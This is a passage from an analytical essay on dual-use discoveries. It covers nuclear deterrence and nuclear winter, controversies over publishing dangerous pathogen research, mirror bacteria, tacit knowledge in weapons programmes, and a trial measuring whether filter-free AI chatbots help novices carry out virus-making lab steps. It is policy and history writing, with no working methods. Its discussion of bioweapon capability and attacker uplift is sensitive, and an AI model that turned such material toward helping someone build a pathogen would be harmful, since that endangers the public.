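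In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons ended a strong army's ability to protect the people behind it. In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's society. When two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the other, neither can win in any useful sense. Jervis expected such states to avoid war with each other, have few serious crises and find it easier to defend what they already held than to take something new.

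Jervis's revolution requires mutual vulnerability, not just one side having a bomb. Brodie was writing about thousands of bombs when the United States had nine. The American arsenal passed his figure of 2,000 in 1955, but the two superpowers could not both count on retaliating after an all-out attack until the 1960s. On this view, fission transformed security, but the change took about 25 years and also needed fusion bombs, missiles and submarines.

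John Mueller, another political scientist, doubts that the bomb was needed to keep the peace. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argues that the great powers had already learned from the Second World War how ruinous such wars were. The United States and the Soviet Union had emerged from it dominant and had much to lose. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolutions abroad and had no plan to conquer Western Europe in a direct war with America. Mueller compares another war like the Second World War to a jump from a fifth-floor window, and a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor. The higher jump is worse, but people who are reasonably content with life will avoid both.

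Jervis replies that leaders can persuade themselves that a conventional war will be short. The German government did so in 1914 and again, with some success at first, in 1939 and 1940. Leaders find it much harder to believe in an easy victory when the enemy can destroy their cities in an afternoon, however well their own army fights. This is a good answer to Mueller's comparison with windows, because people who start wars rarely expect disaster. It does not answer his other point, that neither superpower wanted anything badly enough to start a major war for it. If he is right, the bomb greatly increased the damage a war could do but barely changed the chance of one.

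In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press ask why the superpowers kept competing for decades when, by Jervis's reasoning, mutual vulnerability made extra weapons nearly useless and they should have stopped building and relaxed. They argue that the competition was often rational. A state can lose its ability to retaliate if an enemy learns to find and destroy its weapons, so it has to keep improving them. Leaders also can't know how much retaliation is enough to deter a determined opponent, and some want nuclear weapons to deter conventional attacks as well, which takes a larger force.

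The American navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines supports Lieber and Press's claim that retaliation was less secure than it looked. The size of the arsenals is weaker evidence, because rivalry between armed services and pressure from arms manufacturers could also have produced tens of thousands of warheads. Jervis himself thought that much American nuclear policy was illogical, so he could accept that the superpowers kept competing and blame policymakers for it. Lieber and Press are more convincing on how states behave, while Jervis is more convincing on why neither superpower dared to use its weapons. If Lieber and Press are right, the danger from a nuclear breakthrough is never fixed, because better sensors or more accurate missiles can raise it again without any new discovery in nuclear physics.

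### When a war could threaten civilisation

If each of the 299 American warheads in 1950 had killed 100,000 people, roughly the toll at Hiroshima, together they would have killed about 30 million. That was just over 1% of the world's population, well below the 15% that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. By 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their plan for general war to kill about 600 million people through blast and fallout, more than half of them in the Soviet Union and China, according to *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner. This was about a fifth of everyone alive, not counting deaths from Soviet retaliation. On these figures, the arsenals crossed Bostrom's threshold during the 1950s, most likely after the surge in fusion weapons that began in 1955.

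A nuclear war could also kill people far from any explosion. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues proposed that smoke from burning cities could cause what became known as nuclear winter. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. It could stay there for years, dim the sun and ruin harvests. Nobody had worked this out in the first 38 years of nuclear weapons, so the jump in knowledge came long after countries had built the arsenals that created the danger.

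The most widely cited recent estimate is by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who fed the climate effects into models of crops and fisheries. They assumed that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and a war between the United States and Russia 150 million tonnes. If food trade stopped, the first war would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year, and the second would leave over 5 billion. If the estimate for the smaller war is right, enough bombs to cause a worldwide food crisis existed by about 1949.

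The result depends on a chain of quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × soot per unit of fuel × share that rises high enough

An error in any of these four factors changes the soot estimate, and if each were half as large as assumed, the estimate would fall to one sixteenth. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos (2018) simulated the fire from a single bomb in a suburb and concluded that rain would remove most of the soot from a regional war because it would stay low in the atmosphere. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers objected that the simulated suburb contained too little to burn and that the simulation stopped too soon. In 2020 a group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that both sides could be right about different cities, because smoke from sparse fuel soon washed out while smoke from dense fuel rose high enough to cool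 the climate.

The fires of 1945 are the closest thing to a test of the models. Robock and a colleague looked for cooling after the bombing of Japan's cities and found no effect they could distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. But they estimated that the fires produced only about half a million tonnes of smoke over several months, so the models did not predict a clear signal. In 2025 the American National Academies reviewed the research and found large uncertainties at every stage, from how much would burn to how societies would respond.

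Ord regards human extinction through nuclear winter as a real possibility, though he gives no estimate in his history of the bomb. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, billions die, and the survivors are mainly in places such as Australia that could still grow enough food. Critics have a reasonable case against severe cooling from a small war, but a weaker one against the danger from a large war, because the planners' own 1961 estimate of deaths passed Bostrom's threshold without counting the effects of soot.

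### A period that nobody can rerun

No great powers have fought a declared war against each other since 1945, and Brodie's followers treat this as their main evidence. Suppose that without the bomb such wars would have begun at random, on average once every 50 years. The chance of none in the 81 years to 2026 would be e^(−81/50), or about 20%. The peace would then be about five times as likely if the bomb had prevented every such war as if it had prevented none, so it is useful evidence for the bomb's effect but far from proof.

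The peace between the great powers after 1945 is no evidence against Mueller, who says that reasons other than nuclear weapons had made them unwilling to fight. His theory and Jervis's both predict that peace. A historian could find out which theory is right only by observing the same decades without nuclear weapons. The peace itself is open to dispute, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and whether that was a war between great powers depends on whether China was yet one.

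Smaller rivalries offer more cases but present the same difficulty. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war in the mountains of Kashmir the following year. Jervis's supporters can point out that neither government let the war spread, and his critics can reply that the bomb did not prevent it. The two countries had also kept their fighting in Kashmir limited in 1947 and 1948, when neither had the bomb.

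## Case reports: dual-use discoveries in biology

An atomic bomb requires uranium, a large industrial plant and a government willing to pay for both, whereas biologists work with organisms that copy themselves and normally publish what they find. Since 2001, biologists have argued repeatedly over whether particular results were too dangerous to publish, or even to produce.

### How biology differs from fission

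Fissile material was the main expense of the atomic bomb, but biological material is cheap because viruses and bacteria replicate. A Canadian team recreated the horsepox virus for about $100,000, according to press reports, a tiny fraction of what the wartime uranium plants cost. The comparison exaggerates how easy biology is, because horsepox is not a weapon and the team had decades of experience with related viruses.

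A contagious disease also spreads by itself. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects, and it works much like k in a nuclear chain reaction. If R is 2 and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to over a billion new cases in the thirtieth round, five months later, if nothing slows the spread. A disease keeps spreading as long as it reaches people without immunity. Nobody can change k in a bomb that is already exploding, but people can lower R during an epidemic by isolating the sick or vaccinating the healthy.

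The third difference is that the benefits of biology depend on the same knowledge as the dangers. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* gives the example of pathogen genomes, which scientists need for diagnostic tests and vaccines but which could also help someone make the pathogen. In January 2020, scientists began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the release of the virus's genome. In nuclear science, by contrast, governments could keep bomb designs secret without closing power stations. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, notes that nuclear science is still the most closely guarded field in the world, while life scientists try to share their results as widely as possible.

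### From mousepox to horsepox

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia were looking for a way to control mouse plagues. They engineered a strain of mousepox that was far deadlier than they expected. According to *Dual-use decision making*, it killed all the ordinary mice, including vaccinated ones, and 60% of a genetically resistant breed. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all of that century's wars. People feared that a similar change would make the smallpox vaccine ineffective.

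The Australian government decided that publishing the finding was safer than withholding it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the government did so mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. No known attack has used the finding.

In late 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The attacks made officials much more interested in what biologists published. The following summer Eckard Wimmer's group in New York State announced that it had synthesised infectious poliovirus without starting from a natural sample. This worried people because destroying the last samples of a virus might not get rid of it for good. The geneticist Craig Venter objected that the work had no scientific justification, and some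 members of Congress criticised the journal *Science* for printing it. Wimmer answered that the public needed to know what had become possible. Polio would have made a poor weapon, since most people are vaccinated against it, and no harm is known to have followed.

In 2005 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and their partners reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed around 50 million people, to find out why it was so lethal. A new federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the work and voted unanimously for publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy compared releasing the genome to releasing the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Defenders replied that existing drugs would probably work against the virus and that many people had some immunity from exposure to its descendants. No known harm followed. In *Headwinds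 and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) writes that the controversy faded largely because Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, supported the work.

The next dispute lasted much longer. In late 2011 it became public that Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The advisory board asked both groups to leave out the details of their methods. Influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, the board changed its mind, though six members still voted against Fouchier's paper. Both papers appeared in full in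 mid-2012. The papers were less alarming than the first news reports, because the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had survived.

Fauci argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists needed such experiments to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. He adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one came from a coronavirus. His point about prediction is a little unfair, since the experiments could be useful without predicting which virus would come next. In 2012 the CDC compiled a list of H5N1 mutations to watch for in natural strains, drawing partly on this sort of research. No known outbreak has come from the modified viruses, and nobody has shown that the list has prevented one.

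In 2018, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta published a paper on synthesising horsepox, a virus nobody had seen in nature for decades. The team had made it for a company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not threaten people, but it is closely related to smallpox, so critics saw the paper as proof that someone could bring smallpox back. They added that another safer vaccine was already in late trials. Evans thought that experts already knew smallpox could be remade, and that governments would take the possibility seriously only after a demonstration. Two journals declined the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it on the advice of a committee that judged the benefits greater than the risks, and no known harm has followed.

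The danger from smallpox had already been rising for decades without a new discovery, because countries stopped routine vaccination after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Most people now alive have no protection.

### Esvelt's argument

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the most dangerous thing a virologist could publish is reliable evidence that a particular virus would cause a pandemic. His argument in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) is roughly that thousands of people already have the skills to make a virus whose genome is public, but they could not start a new pandemic at will because nobody knows which of the many animal viruses would spread well among people. A laboratory that found one and published the evidence would remove this obstacle for all of them, and no one could take the information back.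 Because a pandemic can kill millions, Esvelt compares publishing such evidence to handing out nuclear weapons.

His argument applies even to scientists who never alter a virus. Some programmes collect viruses from wild animals and test whether they could infect people. The US Agency for International Development ended one such programme, DEEP VZN, in 2023 after criticism from Esvelt and others.

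Whether identifying a potential pandemic virus does more good than harm depends on how likely each person able to make it is to release it, a probability nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred. Suppose an animal virus has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic naturally, and identifying it beforehand would prevent half the harm. Identification would then reduce the expected harm by 0.05% of a pandemic per year. If 5,000 people could make the virus and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing it, the added risk would be 0.5% per year, ten times the benefit. If each person's chance were one in a hundred million, the benefit would be ten times the risk.

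Natural viruses are a constant threat, and virologists who defend the research say we can't prepare for them without studying what makes them spread. In August 2026 Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that such knowledge is essential for detecting, preventing and treating potentially pandemic diseases. In response, Wain-Hobson asks for one example of a test, drug or vaccine that came from making a pathogen more dangerous. His challenge is reasonable for research that modifies viruses but weaker against the study of natural ones.

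Defenders also point out that experiments with cells and ferrets cannot establish that a virus would spread among people. This weakens Esvelt's argument, which depends on credibly identifying viruses that would, but it also weakens the case for the research. If the results are too unreliable to guide an attacker, health officials can't rely on them much when choosing which vaccine to develop. The defenders' argument is most persuasive for surveillance, where officials can monitor hundreds of strains at little cost and tolerate many false alarms.

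Another reply is that written instructions do not give people laboratory skill. Trials are needed to measure how much skill novices lack, but Esvelt's estimate of thousands refers to people who already have training. He would spend the money on defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection and better protective equipment, because they don't require anyone to identify the next pandemic virus in advance.

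### When publication helps defenders

Esvelt's critics and supporters disagree about the offence–defence balance of a piece of information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to analyse this balance. The paper is about AI research, but Shevlane and Dafoe developed their framework by comparing several fields.

Publishing a discovery does little to help attackers or defenders who already know about it or would soon have made it themselves. Both sides must also be able to understand the result and use it. For defenders, the benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

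Software engineers often favour disclosing a security flaw because disclosure does well on the last three points. A company can usually repair the flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the same holds in their field. It does not automatically hold in biology either, because a vaccine can take years to develop and each person has to receive it separately.

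Publishing the mousepox paper had mixed effects. Shortly after it appeared, two scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier research had made the result predictable. If they were right, the paper gave state weapons programmes little that they could not have found themselves. Less expert attackers learned more but could do almost nothing with it in 2001, because the only declared stocks of smallpox were in two guarded laboratories. Defenders learned not to rely on the vaccine alone. They have since developed antiviral drugs that work differently from the vaccine, and the United States approved the first for smallpox in 2018. However, regulators had to judge its effectiveness from animal studies, and stockpiles would cover only a small share of the population.

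Publishing the mousepox paper in 2001 probably favoured defenders, mainly because attackers could not get smallpox. The horsepox paper weakened that protection seventeen years later. An editor who had correctly judged the mousepox paper safe in 2001 could not have withdrawn it when circumstances changed. Editors therefore need to consider what attackers may be able to do later, which is much harder to judge than what they can do now.

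### Twenty years of oversight

American rules have changed with each controversy:

| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The Fink report recommends reviewing seven kinds of experiment |
| 2012 | First government policy on federally funded "dual use research of concern" |
| 2014 | Universities must review such research; the government pauses funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | The pause ends, and a health department panel starts to review risky proposals one by one |
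| 2024 | A single policy combines and extends these rules, to take effect in May 2025 |
| 2025 | An executive order halts funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| 2026 | A new policy makes the funding ban permanent |

The Fink report introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma". Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that people largely ignored the problem until the H5N1 dispute, and that the debate moved from biosecurity (deliberate misuse) to biosafety (accidents). The 2014 pause followed this shift. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

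President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as the ability to infect another species. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) set a deadline of 120 days for a replacement policy. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

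*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's effect and recreating an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson traces most of the seven to the Fink report. An independent board will review proposals for research that might produce one of these outcomes, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Federal agencies must issue detailed guidance by mid-November. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the review board is running.

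The American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe facilities rather than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of stricter rules thought the wording too vague. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the government wanted to replace a list of named pathogens with a judgement of risk. A judgement can cover new dangers that a list would miss, but without a clear list scientists are unsure what is allowed.

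A ban on federal funding also has limited reach. If the policy had existed since 2001, it would have stopped the 1918 reconstruction and the H5N1 experiments, which American agencies paid for. It would not have covered the Australian mousepox work or the horsepox synthesis, which a company funded in Canada. The poliovirus work is harder to classify, since polio was not extinct. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* notes that government money now accounts for less than half of life science funding. The new policy requires institutions that take federal money to report their privately funded work of this kind, but does not forbid it.

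### Mirror bacteria

In all the earlier cases, the argument began after somebody had done the experiment, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build one.

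*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the early enthusiasm for the idea. In the book *Regenesis*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined mirror organisms as a separate living system, safely contained because it could not interact with ordinary life. Church later signed the 2024 warning, as did Venter and Esvelt. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that this lack of interaction would be dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might not recognise mirror-image versions. The viruses and predators that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to kill mirror bacteria. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

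Mirror bacteria could multiply even if they grew slowly, because a population grows whenever births exceed deaths. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that a shortage of food would slow their growth, since much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for them. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, mostly because viruses and predators kill them. Mirror bacteria that divided half as often would still multiply if their death rate were less than half that of the ordinary bacteria.

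The effect on human health is harder to predict. Some immune defences do not depend on handedness, and some existing antibiotics should still work. The remaining defences could partly make up for those that fail if they work independently, but a single failure could disable the whole chain if each defence has to trigger the next. Cooper and Sweere point to people born with certain immune deficiencies, which disable fewer defences than mirror bacteria might evade. At least 40% of these patients die even with aggressive treatment. The comparison is worrying but imperfect, because these patients face ordinary bacteria that are well adapted to infecting people.

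Nobody can test the worst predictions about mirror organisms without making one. But the scientists think their recommendation would give up little, so it does not require much confidence in those predictions. They would stop only work aimed at creating a living mirror organism and let researchers keep making mirror-image molecules, some of which are useful as drugs. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports on symposia in Japan where one speaker argued that more would be lost, because mirror organisms would greatly speed up the search for new drugs and materials. Adamala and colleagues reply that scientists can make mirror-image molecules in other ways.

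The 38 scientists thought that creating a mirror bacterium would take at least ten years. Katarzyna Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the remaining steps and that none depends on an unforeseen breakthrough. This is close to the map of future dangers that Ćirković proposes, and it gives governments far more notice than physicists had in January 1939. But progress has continued, and researchers in Minnesota reported in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could grow and divide for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

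Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about fission to protect the world from it. The 38 scientists who warned about mirror life instead published their warning with a 299-page technical report. A RAND study, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, supports openness because the materials and expertise are spread around the world and secrecy would make rival countries suspicious. A reckless person may also learn from published work what to aim for, but anyone who tried to create mirror life today would still face years of unsolved problems.

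Institutions have responded faster than in earlier cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a first step towards regulation. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. There is still no binding worldwide ban, and scientists disagree about which research to restrict, because the techniques that would help create a mirror bacterium also produce useful molecules.

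### What a run of alarms is worth

Five results caused alarm between 2001 and 2018, but no known attack or outbreak has come from any of them. Possible explanations are low risk, restraint and luck. All five papers appeared in full, so secrecy can't be the reason. Any restraint must have come from careful laboratories and from people who could have misused the results but did not want to.

The record is too short to show that the risk is low. By 2026 the five papers had been public for a combined 92 years. The rule of three used earlier for Bostrom's urn gives an upper limit of 3/92, or about 3% per paper per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe from the five papers over the next ten years would be about 80%. Almost everyone believes the risk is lower than that, but they base this belief on what they know about laboratories and attackers, not on the record.

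Other evidence suggests that few people have both the skill and the desire to cause a pandemic. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme until 1992, so states have had the desire, but a state may hesitate to release a disease that could spread back to its own people. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist at an army laboratory. If it was right, the attacker was an expert with privileged access who used a long-known agent that doesn't spread from person to person, and he did not need a new discovery.

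Accidents are a separate danger, with a worse record. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which people caused exposure to high-risk pathogens, most of them by accident. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the data the group had requested. If the pandemic did begin with research, it began while scientists were still debating how large that risk was.

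## Trials and fieldwork: how far published knowledge carries people

Defenders of open publication argue that written instructions do not give people laboratory skill. If they are right, a jump in knowledge can go years without much changing what people can do in practice. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested this for the atomic bomb by asking young physicists to design one from public sources. Researchers have since interviewed weapons scientists about how they learned their work, and have put beginners into biology laboratories to see how far they get.

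### Three physicists and a library

In spring 1964, a few months before China's first nuclear test, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning one that would give a small country some influence in foreign affairs. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew how many countries would follow the first four nuclear powers. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the surviving documents, the physicists could read only unclassified literature but had computers and some technical help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

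The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler uranium design used at Hiroshima, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore. By Dobson's account, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

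The report caused a stir when it became public in 2003 because, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, it was a decades-old official study concluding that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. But according to the Nuclear Museum, two Livermore critics, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, ran the design through the laboratory's own computer codes and got results that disagreed with the physicists' calculations. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

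The three physicists also had advantages that another group might lack. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb could work, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Even they saw no way to design a credible fusion bomb without testing it.

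The physicists did not have to build anything. In the project's own cost estimate, plutonium was the main expense, at about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it with several hundred staff. Design had also been a small share of the Manhattan Project's cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence that able physicists could work out a design from a library, but it did not test whether they could have produced the plutonium or built the weapon.

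### What designers could not write down

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, draw between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. A cyclist's sense of balance is a familiar example, since no one learns to ride from a manual.

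MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of the bomb's spread and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" the bomb. A government that wanted one later would partly have to reinvent it, even if it had all the documents.

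Dobson and Selden's success counts against the strongest version of this argument. They lacked the wartime designers' tacit knowledge, yet they reached a credible design in three years. A few good physicists may therefore be able to reinvent an early type of fission bomb in a few years. But a credible design on paper is not yet a weapon that a government can manufacture, maintain and trust. Frank told officials that many people after the war had imagined an atomic secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper, while most technical people thought that understanding was much harder to pass on.

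The Soviet bomb is a poor test of either view, because the shortage of uranium could explain much of the delay after Hiroshima as easily as a lack of skill could. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, chemists, specialists in electronics, processing plants, a test site and an institution that can manage a large construction project. A state that fails could lack any of these, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much a lack of skill contributed.

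### Money, staff and published methods

Dennis's list is shorter for biology, because the material copies itself and the equipment is common. Two researchers have asked whether the need for skill and organisation is still an obstacle. Kathleen Vogel (*Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, 2013) interviewed members of Eckard Wimmer's laboratory about the synthesis of poliovirus that had alarmed Congress in 2002. She found that one preparation could fail even when people followed the written procedure, though published methods made the work look routine. She also found that newcomers learned the preparation by working beside someone who already did it well.

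Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet and American programmes for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for decades. When it moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, the plant received written procedures from military laboratories that had already done the work. The staff still needed several years, and the managers had to bring in experienced people from those laboratories. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly blames secrecy, because scientists in one institute often did not know what others had tried and so could not learn from their failures.

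The Soviet programme eventually succeeded. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, which left little doubt that the material worked. The programme's history suggests that a determined state can hire or train the experts it lacks, but that documents alone do not save it the time this takes.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had no state support, but it had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no one is known to have died. The anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain that is harmless to people. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring many more, though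 this was far from the mass slaughter its leader wanted.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of Aum's failure to how the cult worked. Its leader gave important jobs to loyal followers, kept teams apart and demanded quick results, and nobody had practical experience with the organisms. A group with more patient leaders might avoid these mistakes, so Aum is weak evidence about what the next group could do. It is stronger evidence that money, scientific education and a library are not enough to succeed.

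Fieldwork of this kind has two weaknesses. Interviewers mostly reach people from programmes that were discovered or closed, and former weapons scientists may overstate how difficult their work was. An experiment with a control group avoids both problems, but its setting is much more artificial.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether AI chatbots give beginners "uplift", meaning practical ability beyond what they would have with the internet alone. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus, in this case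 a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

A computer randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access only, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

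Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

The AI group did somewhat better on the steps toward that goal. In cell culture, the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The researchers tracked 22 steps across all the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

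After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this type was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, it carries less weight than the planned comparison. The same model gave an estimate of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an equally wide interval, so one cannot multiply three gains of 1.4 to get a nearly threefold gain for the sequence.

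The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled a beginner's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The results did rule out what many experts had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would finish, but only four did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, were closest, with 16%.

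Some details of these results count against the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. Hong and colleagues had assumed that cell culture would be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group struggled most with analysing genetic sequences on a screen, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such errors are failures of explicit knowledge, and better models could make fewer of them.

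A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything, and did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified. A 5 to 7% success rate still matters when many people might try. Bostrom guesses that more than 8,000 people alive would destroy civilisation if they could, and 6% of 8,000 is almost 500. Few of those people would have a stocked laboratory or eight free weeks, and the trial did not measure how many would get past the steps it left out.

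### Experts, newer models and work on paper

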